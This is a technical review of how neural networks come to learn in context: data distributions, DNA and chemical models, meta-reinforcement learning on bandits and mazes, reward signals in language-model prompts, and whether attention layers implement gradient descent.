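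Large language models both remember facts and learn from examples, but the networks in most of these experiments did only one of the two well. Chan and colleagues got both by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the *r*-th most common character is proportional to 1/*r*^α. With α = 1, the network memorised the ten most common characters and looked up the labels of new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with α close to 1. The match is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best α may differ under other training conditions. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that a distribution with more weight on rare cases helps a model select the right task but makes it generalise worse when training data are limited.

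### Are language and attention necessary?

Spontaneous meta-learning does not require training on language. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained predominantly to predict the next letter of DNA. They wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit, and encoded the bits as randomly chosen DNA letters. Each prompt gave examples of one rule, followed by a new string to transform. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the number of examples, and with 128 examples the two larger models passed 40%. Guessing the most common output did much worse and did not improve with more examples.

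Evo2 also did better than Qwen3, a family of language models of similar size, but the comparison may be unfair. Long runs of a few repeated symbols are normal in DNA but rare in text, and Qwen3's scores rose sharply when the strings were written in zeros and ones. Evo2's ability to do the task at all matters more than the comparison, because nobody wrote the genome as a set of worked examples, and it is hard to see how the model could have memorised these particular rules from it.

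The role of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each input item with earlier ones, is more complicated. When Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, none did better than chance on new characters. Yet Hochreiter and colleagues' LSTM did learn from examples in a set-up where memorising a single answer could not work, whereas memorising was an option with the Omniglot data. The architecture may therefore affect which solution training finds when there are several, even if architectures other than the transformer can learn in context.

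A chemical system can do at least part of the job without attention. Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, simulated a mixture of substances that turn into one another. In a typical set-up there were five substances, and the input was a list of four items and a query identical to one of them. The system had to indicate which item matched. The input set the speed of each reaction:

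$$k_r = \exp(\mathbf{K}_r \cdot \mathbf{z})$$

The vector **z** contains the four items and the query. Gradient descent adjusts **K**ᵣ, a list of weights for reaction *r*. The reactions run until the concentrations settle, and a weighted sum of the concentrations gives the answer.

In the chemical network, each reaction speed depends on the whole input at once, whereas a transformer would compare the query with each item separately. Training adjusts the weights so that a match with the second item, for example, produces a recognisable mix of concentrations. After training, accuracy was close to 100%, even on items from classes that were not in the training data. This required enough adjustable weights. With two items to choose from, a network with two substances got only about half the answers right, while three substances were enough.

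The training data mattered too. When Floyd and colleagues trained a network on a few classes with little variation, it was accurate on those classes but not on new ones, so it had memorised them. Adding classes didn't help when there were only 250 training examples, so the network needed more data as well as more variety.

This was deliberate meta-learning, because the researchers built the matching task for that purpose. Finding an identical item is also much simpler than finding a rule, and closer to looking something up than to learning. The simulations show that a system can handle new items in context without a built-in mechanism for comparing them one by one, but not that chemistry, or anything else without attention, would develop this ability from data that nobody had arranged.

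### Copying, rules and practice

Much of what a language model gains from context comes from repetition. If a text contains "Harry Potter" once, the next "Harry" is probably followed by "Potter" too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when transformers develop the components that complete such repeated pairs. Whether these components formed depended largely on how often pairs of words recur within a context and how reliably the first word predicts the second. They did not form when contexts had 16 or fewer words or word pieces. The amount of text per training step predicted when they would appear, and model size made no significant difference.

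Learning to infer a relation from examples in context apparently doesn't depend on first becoming good at copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained one model with a billion weights in the usual way. To remove the incentive to copy, they trained another with a loss that left out every word piece it could have predicted from an earlier repeated pair, which excluded 31.7% of the training text. The second model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences. But on 34 tasks that required more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after five examples with other countries, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the second model scored higher, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%. The main comparison used one training run per method, so the exact gaps may be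 partly luck.

Other experiments also suggest that different data produce different abilities:

- *Contrast Matters* (2026) finds that repetition within a context is not enough. Contrast within the context is what separates learning from the examples from copying their labels indiscriminately.
- In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), training on data generated by self-play improved performance on all six in-context tasks. Text from a fixed artificial grammar helped a lot with recalling associated pairs but only a little with the other five.
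- *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a period of training on abstract synthetic data before natural text tended to make in-context abilities appear earlier, though not the ability to complete patterns.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, looked more closely at what kind of practice a model needs. In each prompt, they defined made-up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations, and asked for the fourth. A model could get the right answer by combining the two definitions, or a wrong one by copying an ending from the most similar example. Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the right answer, six clearly preferred the copied one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since a model with 12 billion weights copied while one with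 1.7 billion combined the definitions.

Yang and colleagues then trained a small model further on three kinds of text. A billion word pieces of real passages that define a term and use it later did not change how the model handled the made-up endings. Synthetic documents that defined endings and then required them taught it to produce the missing form. Exercises built from rewritten real documents made it better at following prompts that gave familiar labels new meanings, but did not improve its performance on the made-up endings.

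## Do agents trained on reward come to run a reinforcement learning algorithm of their own?

Most of the inner learners described so far make predictions and see the right answer after each one. An agent that acts for reward sees only the reward for the action it took, not what the alternatives would have brought, so it has to decide how much to experiment. In 2016, two research groups showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a network that learns from reward in this way with its weights fixed. People later disagreed about whether the result should have been surprising.

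### One arm pays, the other doesn't

In one version of the bandit, the slot-machine problem from earlier, the agent chooses between two options called arms. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and a coin toss at the start of each task decides which is which. The agent has ten pulls.

An agent that always pulls the same arm earns 10 in half the tasks and nothing in the rest, so it averages 5. Switching between the arms in a fixed order doesn't help, because each pull has an even chance of giving a reward. But an agent that tries one arm, then stays with it if it gave a reward and switches if it didn't, averages 9.5, because its first pull earns 0.5 on average and the other nine earn 1 each. No strategy can average more, because the agent knows nothing about the arms before its first pull.

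Training favours a network that remembers what a pull earned, for the same reason as with many mazes. An update that makes the agent pull left more often has no lasting benefit, but an update that makes the second pull depend on the result of the first helps whichever arm pays. A network that uses the first result this way is already a very simple inner learner.

### Three conditions

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs on bandit problems and several harder ones. At each step, the network received its last action, the resulting reward and any other observation. Its memory lasted throughout a task and was reset before the next one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights during training, and the researchers froze them for the tests.

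Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently developed nearly the same idea in *RL²*. Their agent keeps its memory across several attempts at one task, such as a maze, and training maximises the total reward over all the attempts. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out, this encourages the agent to explore quickly without a separate exploration bonus, because what it discovers early raises its later rewards.

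Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, writing with other DeepMind colleagues in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), argue that three conditions together are enough to produce a second learning algorithm:

- The system has a memory, and its inputs include its recent actions and rewards.
- Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights.
- It trains on a series of related tasks.

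The bandit and the mazes show why memory and a variety of tasks matter. Wang and colleagues also tested networks without the reward input, and these did no better than chance on any of the bandits.

### How good are the learned algorithms?

Real bandit problems are harder because the arms pay out only some of the time. Duan and colleagues gave each arm a random probability of paying 1 and compared their network with algorithms that people had designed for the purpose. One was the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for a closely related problem in which the pulls never end but later rewards count for less. Another was a greedy rule that always picks the arm with the best average so far. These are average total rewards over 1,000 bandits:

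| Problem | Random choice | Greedy rule | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network matched the Gittins index on the smaller problems but did worse on the largest. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it then performed as well as the index. So the network could represent a better algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found.

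In a maze experiment, an agent trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two attempts at each. On new mazes, it took an average of 52 steps to reach the target on the first attempt and 39 on the second. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and explored the maze again. It did not improve further on later attempts, which averaged about 43 steps.

Wang and colleagues were more interested in whether the inner learner would learn the structure of its training tasks. In one experiment, each task had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, and the position of the good arm changed from task to task. The eleventh arm gave a reward between 0.1 and 1 that indicated the good arm's position (0.2 meant the second arm, for example). The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then the good arm four times. This strategy gives an average total reward of 20.55,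 compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one until the good one is found. Two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, never used the clue because they treat the arms as unrelated.

Such specialisation can hurt performance on other problems. Networks trained on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities added up to 1 did well on similar pairs, but did worse than other networks when the arms were independent. We would expect the same from a Bayesian learner with the wrong prior.

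The learned algorithm can also differ from the algorithm that trained the network. In Wang and colleagues' 2018 simulations, a network with fixed weights revised its estimates faster when the arms' payouts changed quickly and slower when they were stable. Nobody programmed this adjustment, and the learning rate of the outer training process stayed the same.

### Monkeys, pictures and a two-step choice

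In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After the monkeys had chosen several times, Harlow replaced the pair with two new objects. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After a lot of practice, they needed only one choice to find out which object hid the food, and then picked it every time.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a task with photographs on a simulated screen. The agent had to aim its view at one of two pictures. One picture in each pair gave a reward of 1 and the other gave a reward of −1. In the tests, the weights were fixed and the pictures were new. Successful networks guessed on the first choice and were nearly perfect from the second onwards. They used the same strategy as in the bandit with one rewarded arm, except that they also had to recognise the pictures when the pictures changed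 sides.

Only 14 of the 50 networks reached this level, so the three conditions don't guarantee success within a given amount of training. The failures don't necessarily mean that the learning strategy was hard to find, because many networks spent much of their training learning to keep looking at the screen.

Another experiment used a test that neuroscientists developed to distinguish simple habits from planning. In each round, the agent chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state 1 80% of the time and to state 2 otherwise, while B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

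Suppose the agent picks A, happens to land in state 2, and gets a reward. A learner that repeats rewarded actions will pick A again, while one that considers where actions lead will switch to B, which is more likely to take it back to state 2. The algorithm that trained the networks was of the first kind, known as model-free. But with their weights fixed, the trained networks switched to B, as a planner with a model of the task would.

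The networks may not have learned to plan. In their 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues suspected that they had not, because a model-free system can behave in the same way if it represents the situation suitably. Their more detailed analysis in 2018, which covered the previous five rounds, rules out one such explanation. Even so, the task doesn't require looking ahead. Only the state that gives more reward changes, so a network can keep track of that and store the matching action in its weights.

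### A parallel with the brain

According to the standard theory of reward learning in the brain, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and this signal strengthens or weakens the connections between nerve cells. But cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also seem to track recent choices and rewards through their activity. Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex and the regions linked to it by slowly adjusting their connections, and that the resulting network learns quickly through its activity.

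Some otherwise puzzling findings fit this account. In one earlier experiment, monkeys looked at two targets, only one of which earned them juice, and the targets sometimes swapped roles. Once a monkey had seen that one target's value had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, before it had any new experience with that other target. The trained network's prediction errors showed the same pattern because the network predicted reward from a memory state that recorded which target was currently rewarded.

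In another experiment, researchers blocked rats' dopamine signals whenever a particular lever gave a reward, and the rats chose that lever less often. The usual explanation is that the missing signal changed the connections between their neurons. Wang and colleagues got a similar shift in a network with fixed weights by altering the signal it received about its rewards. Dopamine might therefore also be an input to the fast learner.

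The simulations reproduce the general patterns in existing data, but other theories may do so too. New experiments testing the predictions of Wang and colleagues would be more informative. For example, they predict that disrupting dopamine while an animal is first learning the two-step task should keep it from developing the planning-like behaviour.

### Should anyone have been surprised?

Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist and co-author of both Wang papers, has said the discovery was unplanned. In an interview that Adam Scholl summarised in 2020, Botvinick recalled that colleagues were training a recurrent network on related tasks when they noticed that it had itself become a learning algorithm. He thought that under the three conditions "you can't avoid this happening". Scholl took the account as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimizers, models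 that search for options that score well on an objective of their own.

Meta-learning was less spontaneous in the published experiments than in this story. Both groups chose collections of related tasks and fed the rewards back to the network, and Duan and colleagues set out to learn a reinforcement learning algorithm. A navigation experiment by Piotr Mirowski and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues discuss, comes closer to spontaneous meta-learning. The goal moved to a new place in each episode. The agent took about 100 steps to find it the first time and about 30 on later visits in the same episode, while a version without memory didn't get faster. Mirowski and colleagues had not described this as meta-learning.

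Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result followed from basic theory. When an agent can't see everything that matters, its best action generally depends on what it has observed so far. Reinforcement learning should find a policy close to the best one, so we should expect that policy to use the agent's past observations. Shah was happy to call this learning, but saw no reason for the result to change anyone's mind.

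The theory is indeed old. Duan and colleagues trace the idea of treating an unknown task as a hidden part of the situation to work on control theory from 1960. Let *b* be the agent's belief about which task it faces, meaning the probability it gives to each possibility after what it has seen. With *n* steps left, the highest total reward it can expect is

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r + V_{n-1}(b') \mid b, a \,\bigr], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

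Here *a* is an action, *r* is the reward it earns, and *b′* is the belief after updating on that reward with Bayes' rule. An action's value under the formula includes both its immediate reward and the benefit of what the agent will learn from it. In the bandit where only one arm gives reward, the formula gives 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 for ten pulls.

The "max" in the formula means comparing all the actions, which is a search. A trained network needn't carry out this search when it runs, because training could have stored the right action for each belief, as in amortised inference. A network that searches and one that uses stored actions would behave the same way on these tasks, so Shah thought the experiments give almost no evidence about whether a network searches internally. On that point the objection seems right.

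Shah's argument is weaker on whether the experiments were informative at all. The theory describes the best policy, and the experiments show how close training gets to it. Training got very close on small bandits but not on those with 50 arms, and only 14 of 50 networks mastered the picture task. Shah acknowledged many exceptions to the expectation that training finds a near-optimal policy.

Another doubt is that the networks may have learned only a rule of thumb, such as "stay after a reward, switch otherwise". That rule works perfectly when one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. But in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent following the rule there would pick the better arm only 75% of the time from the second pull on, however long the task lasted, because each choice depends only on the last result. It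 would average about 62 rewards over 100 pulls.

The Bayes-optimal agent instead keeps a running score, like the difference between heads and tails for the two coins. It adds 1 for each result that favours the left arm (a win on the left or a loss on the right) and subtracts 1 for each result that favours the right. Pulling left when the score is positive and right when it is negative averages about 74 wins in 100 pulls, compared with 75 for always pulling the better arm. Wang and colleagues report that networks trained on such pairs performed about as well as the Gittins index, which a network limited to the simple rule could hardly have done.

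The better-supported view is that these networks keep the statistics a Bayes-optimal agent needs, as Ortega and colleagues argued they should. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks that were almost indistinguishable from the optimum on bandit tasks. They also showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of meta-learning, so further training has no tendency to change it. Keeping these statistics is still very different from searching for ways to achieve a goal. Developers have to deal with the result even though it was predictable, because the theory implies that they should expect a learner whenever rewards depend on something the agent has to find out.

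### Rewards in a language model's prompt

Language models can receive rewards in their context too. A program can show a model its earlier attempts at a problem with a score for each, then ask for another attempt. If the attempts get better, is the model doing reinforcement learning without changing its weights?

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward is enough for a language model to improve over repeated attempts at a task. One test used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 saw all its earlier attempts and their scores, which it had produced itself by rating how promising each step looked. The instructions alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best answer based on earlier successes. The model solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when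 it made 50 independent attempts and 47% when it received written criticism instead of scores.

These figures count a problem as solved if any of the 50 attempts succeeded, which favours methods that produce varied answers. Song and colleagues therefore tested a version that always asked for something new and gave no scores. It did clearly worse, but it changed both the instructions and the rewards. Performance also dropped when they kept the scores but set them all to zero. Zero scores imply that every attempt was hopeless, so this isn't quite the same as giving no reward.

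Their best evidence comes from a task whose answer the model can't work out from its attempts alone. The model had to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training ended, and it was given scores for how much of the real abstract's wording it had reproduced. The scores kept rising over 200 rounds, whereas independent attempts and written self-criticism soon stopped helping. This is hard to explain unless the model got some information from the scores.

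*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the reward more directly by falsifying it. The bandit shows why this is a good test. If someone inverted the reward signal, an agent using the stay-or-switch rule would leave the rewarding arm and stay with the other, and its average would fall from 9.5 to 0.5.

Nothing like that happened to the language model. Kwon and colleagues had Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, make repeated attempts at programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments that Song and colleagues had also used. The model did better when it could see earlier attempts, but the improvement was almost the same when the rewards were random or left out. With inverted rewards, it did slightly worse on the programming problems but still much better than with no earlier attempts.

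They then gave six models fixed sets of five earlier attempts, changing only the rewards. The attempts didn't help in 213 of 360 cases. In another 133, they helped, but the true rewards failed to beat random rewards, inverted rewards or both. The true rewards beat both in only 14 cases. This count may understate the effect of rewards, because a tie between true rewards and either alternative counts as a failure to beat it, and a problem on which every version gets the same score can't show any effect.

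The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B, with five others in the fixed test |
| Earlier attempts shown | As many as fit | Up to ten |
| Test of the reward's role | Set to zero, or removed with new instructions | Inverted, randomised or removed |
| Score used in that test | Best attempt so far | Average reward |

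Kwon and colleagues provide the better test of what causes the improvement, because they changed only the rewards. Their result applies most clearly to small and medium-sized models, and they didn't test any with more than 100 billion weights or any trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. Song and colleagues show that the whole procedure can work very well with a stronger model, and their experiment with abstracts suggests that rewards can contribute. Their other results don't establish how much of the improvement comes from the rewards and how much from seeing earlier attempts and being told to vary them.

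The contrast with the bandit agents probably comes from training. Those agents could earn more than chance only by using their reward input. A model that learns to continue text gets far more practice at following patterns in its context than at improving on scored attempts. When Kwon and colleagues showed Qwen ten earlier programs without scores, the share of its new programs that matched one of them rose from 16% to 34%. Adding the true scores shifted this copying only slightly towards the better programs. The model reproduced the worst program in 0.7% of its answers when it saw no earlier attempts, and in 2.5% when it saw that program with its low score. An agent that keeps a record of its failures may therefore become more likely to repeat them, even if the record labels them as failures.

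## What learning algorithm does a trained transformer run?

In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained transformers on worked examples of linear functions. With its weights fixed, such a transformer could fit a new function about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. Several methods can produce nearly the same line, so this accuracy doesn't show which one the transformer uses. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that each attention layer takes a step of gradient descent on a small model held in the activations. This proposal is specific enough to check against a network's weights, and they confirmed it for very simple transformers. The evidence that language models also work this way is much weaker.

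### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

An attention layer multiplies each input item by three weight matrices to get three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then scores every item by how well its key matches the current item's query, measured by their dot product. Finally, it multiplies each item's value by its score and adds the results to the current item.

Standard transformers first pass the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. *Linear attention* leaves this out, so for values *v*, keys *k* and the current query *q*, the layer adds

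$$\sum_i v_i \,(k_i \cdot q)$$

Now suppose the context contains N examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, and a linear model with weights *w* predicts w·x. Half the average squared error, and the change that one step of gradient descent makes to *w*, are

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

If *w* starts at zero, the term w·xᵢ disappears. After one step, the model's prediction for a new input x is

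$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

Linear attention computes exactly this if the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the query is the new input x, and the values are the answers yᵢ multiplied by η/N. The weight matrices only have to select the right part of each item and scale it. The network never needs to compute *w* explicitly.

For example, take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line y = 2x, and a step size of 0.4. The learned slope is (0.4/2) × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, which correctly predicts 6 at x = 3. Now replace the second point with (3, 6), which lies on the same line. The same step size gives a slope of (0.4/2) × (2×1 + 6×3) = 4, which predicts 12 at x = 3, even though the context contains the correct answer, 6.

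The ideal step size is N divided by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 0.4 for the first pair of points and 0.2 for the second. But the step size is part of the layer's weights, so it suits only inputs like those in training. More steps of the same size wouldn't help with the second pair, because the slope would keep alternating between 4 and 0.

With a suitable step size, a transformer can take several steps of gradient descent, one per layer. Each layer subtracts its predictions from the answers, and the next layer fits the remaining errors. With the first pair of points and a step size of 0.2, the first layer finds a slope of 1 and leaves errors of 1 and 2. The second layer adds 0.5 to the slope and the third adds 0.25, so the total approaches 2.

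### What training finds

To see whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten examples each. Each input was a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and each problem used a new random linear function. They compared the trained layer with one whose weights they had set by hand to take a gradient step with the best step size for these problems.

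The trained and hand-set layers agreed almost perfectly in their predictions and in how those predictions changed with the input. Their weights also matched, and averaging them after a correction for scale gave a layer that worked as well as either. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the trained layer's errors grew just like those of gradient descent with a fixed step size.

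This is good evidence about that layer, but a single linear layer can implement few algorithms. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues showed that the best weights for it carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which can use different step sizes in different directions. So training found the best solution the architecture allows, which happens to be a gradient step. We can't infer from this what training would find in a network that can implement more algorithms.

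In fact, deeper linear networks did not use plain gradient descent. Networks with two or five layers generally did better than two or five ordinary steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe them with a modified algorithm, GD++, which also changes the inputs from one layer to the next:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j$$

Here X contains all the inputs in the context, *I* is the identity matrix and γ is a small number set in training. The change shrinks inputs most in the directions where they are largest, which partly corrects for an unsuitable step size. In the earlier example, suppose one layer only shrinks the inputs, with γ = 0.05, and the next takes a gradient step. The squared inputs of the first pair of points add up to 5, so the first layer multiplies those inputs by 0.75. For the second pair they add up to 10, so it multiplies them by 0.5. With a step size of 0.71,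 the predictions at x = 3 are 6 and about 5.3, instead of 6 and 12.

GD++ matched the trained networks almost perfectly. However, von Oswald and colleagues turned to it because plain gradient descent didn't fit, and for five layers they had to tune a step size and a γ for each layer. Averaging the five-layer network's weights with the hand-set ones also reduced accuracy, at least with their simple correction for scale. This match is therefore weaker evidence than the single-layer match.

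The match was also worse for softmax attention, which practical transformers use, and achieving this match required small changes to the architecture. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### Building an objective, then optimising it

In most of those experiments, the training problems were regression problems, and each input came already joined to its answer. Language model training has neither feature, so von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item was a list of numbers made by multiplying the previous item by a matrix and adding noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the model had to estimate the matrix from the items so far.

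They proposed that the trained network works in two stages. First, its early layers copy neighbouring items together, which turns the sequence into worked examples: after s₁ came s₂, after s₂ came s₃, and so on. These examples define an inner objective,

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \left\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\|^2$$

where Φ is an estimate of the matrix, held in the activations. The later layers then find a Φ that makes this error small and apply it to the current item to predict the next one. Von Oswald and colleagues call this mechanism a mesa-optimizer, although whether it deserves the name depends on the definition.

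Good evidence supports the copying stage. After training, a linear formula could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When the task required a longer memory, a linear formula could recover several earlier items.

For the second stage, a single linear layer again matched one gradient step almost exactly. More importantly, standard softmax transformers with three and seven layers improved with longer contexts in almost the same way as three and seven steps, respectively, of an algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues had derived. They tuned the algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers, so this match is more convincing than the one with GD++. They also found that the next item was easier to read from the activations of deeper layers, but this is weak evidence about how the transformers compute their predictions, because any network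 that predicts well must have its answer by the last layer.

The inner objective can be slightly wrong for a new task. After training on sequences, the same transformers could solve regression problems written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …. But they paired every item with the next one, so they also treated x₂ as the answer to y₁. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs to the n correct ones. The error briefly rose before it fell, as it sometimes does in large language models. Placing a trained separator between examples helped a lot.

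### When does training reach a gradient step?

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved when this happens for one linear attention layer. They studied sequences in which each item is the previous one multiplied by a fixed diagonal matrix. The diagonal entries are complex numbers of size 1, so no coordinate grows or shrinks. The proof assumes that training starts from weights with a special diagonal form and takes infinitely small steps.

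Under these assumptions, the trained transformer performs one step of gradient descent if the first item satisfies a certain condition, which holds, for example, when its coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution with mean zero and finite moments. But this doesn't guarantee good predictions. If the coordinates come from a normal distribution, the prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the context.

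The reason is the same as in the example with the slope of 4. In a long sequence, a coordinate of size x needs a step size of 1/x², but the layer has only one step size for everything. For a normal distribution with variance σ², training settles on

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

The prediction is then x²/(5σ²) times the correct value, and since x² averages σ², this factor averages 1/5. Large coordinates affect a squared-error loss most, so training produces a step size that is far too small for typical ones. If every sequence instead starts with a single non-zero coordinate of the same size, one step size works for all of them and the predictions become correct.

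Training doesn't always produce a model that runs plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues proved that it doesn't when every sequence starts with a list of ones, and their simulations suggested that the model learns a preconditioned step instead. When they started other simulations from ordinary random weights instead of the special ones, the trained layer used different step sizes for different coordinates, but its predictions were no better.

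### Does the result carry over to language models?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary language-model training do so on any well-defined task. Training small networks on regression supports the first claim but gives little reason to believe the second, because a language model is trained on many kinds of text and its prompts seldom consist of number pairs from a single family of functions.

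Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a claim of the second sort, that in-context learning in language models is implicit finetuning. Their argument uses the fact that one can rewrite the output of linear attention as a matrix times the query:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Bigl(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Bigr) q$$

Linear attention multiplies each query by a matrix, the sum of the outer products of values and keys. A gradient step changes the weights of a linear layer by a matrix of the same form, with error signals in place of the values and inputs in place of the keys. Any linear attention layer can therefore be described as a weight update, whatever its values are, even in an untrained network. The layer does gradient descent in a useful sense only if its values are the error signals of some loss and the update reduces that loss. The description is mostly a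 new name for attention, because the algebra doesn't show that either condition holds.

Dai and colleagues also reported that in-context learning and finetuning behave similarly on real tasks. But they used an unusual kind of finetuning. It went through the examples once, in the same order as in the prompt, and changed only the weights that produce the keys and values, so some of the similarity was built in. Two methods that improve a model's performance on a task may also change its activations in similar ways without sharing an algorithm.

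Shen and colleagues tested the claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. They put eight examples of a news-classification task in ten orders and found that the model's output depended on the order, whereas gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. The similarity between in-context learning and finetuning on three measures of performance also varied with the task, the model and the number of examples. They concluded that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

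These results count strongly against Dai and colleagues' claim, because Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model's own weights. They count less against the idea that a transformer runs gradient descent on a small model held in its activations, which could behave quite differently from finetuning. Sensitivity to the order of examples doesn't rule out this idea either, because a transformer that reads from left to right might update the small model as each example arrives. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes constructions that do this with a step size that never shrinks, so the small model may not settle on the best answer.

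Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-set weights with those of real models. In a model the size of LLaMA, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices contain far fewer values close to zero. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices have to match, which weakens this argument. A more serious difficulty is that the hand-set weights include the number of examples, N, which changes from prompt to prompt.

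### Other algorithms that would fit

Besides gradient descent, there are several other explanations of how a trained transformer uses the examples in its prompt. Some researchers think that transformers average over hypotheses by Bayes' rule, and others think that they use faster optimisation methods, such as Newton's. The examples may instead only help the model recognise a task it learned in training. A model might also copy the answer from the most similar example, much as some transformer components complete repeated pairs of words.

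These methods give different answers in the earlier example, where the correct prediction at x = 3 is always 6:

| Method | Points (1, 2) and (2, 4) | Points (1, 2) and (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, step size 0.4 | 6 | 12 |
| Shrink the inputs, then take a gradient step | 6 | 5.3 |
| One step of Newton's method | 6 | 6 |
| Bayesian average over slopes | 5 | 5.5 |
| Recognise the known task "double the input" | 6 | 6 |
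| Copy from the most similar example | 4 | 6 |

The Bayesian row assumes a prior in which slopes follow a normal distribution around zero, and that noise in the answers has the same variance. The average slope is then Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 1), which is slightly too low because the prior pulls it towards zero.

The first four methods are closely related. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, which here is the average squared input, to get the right step size. GD++ does part of this correction. The algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues derived for next-item prediction uses most of its layers to approximate the same correction, then takes a single gradient step. With enough layers, it reaches the least-squares solution with a penalty on large weights, which is also the Bayesian answer for suitable normal distributions. A transformer could therefore use gradient descent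 to calculate the Bayesian answer.

Task recognition is a more distinct alternative, but the table can't be used to tell it apart from line fitting because the model already knows the slope of 2. Suppose the model knows only the slopes 2 and −1, and the examples are (1, 2.5) and (2, 5). If it recognises tasks, it would choose the slope of 2 and still predict 6 at x = 3. If it fits a line, it would get close to the correct 7.5.

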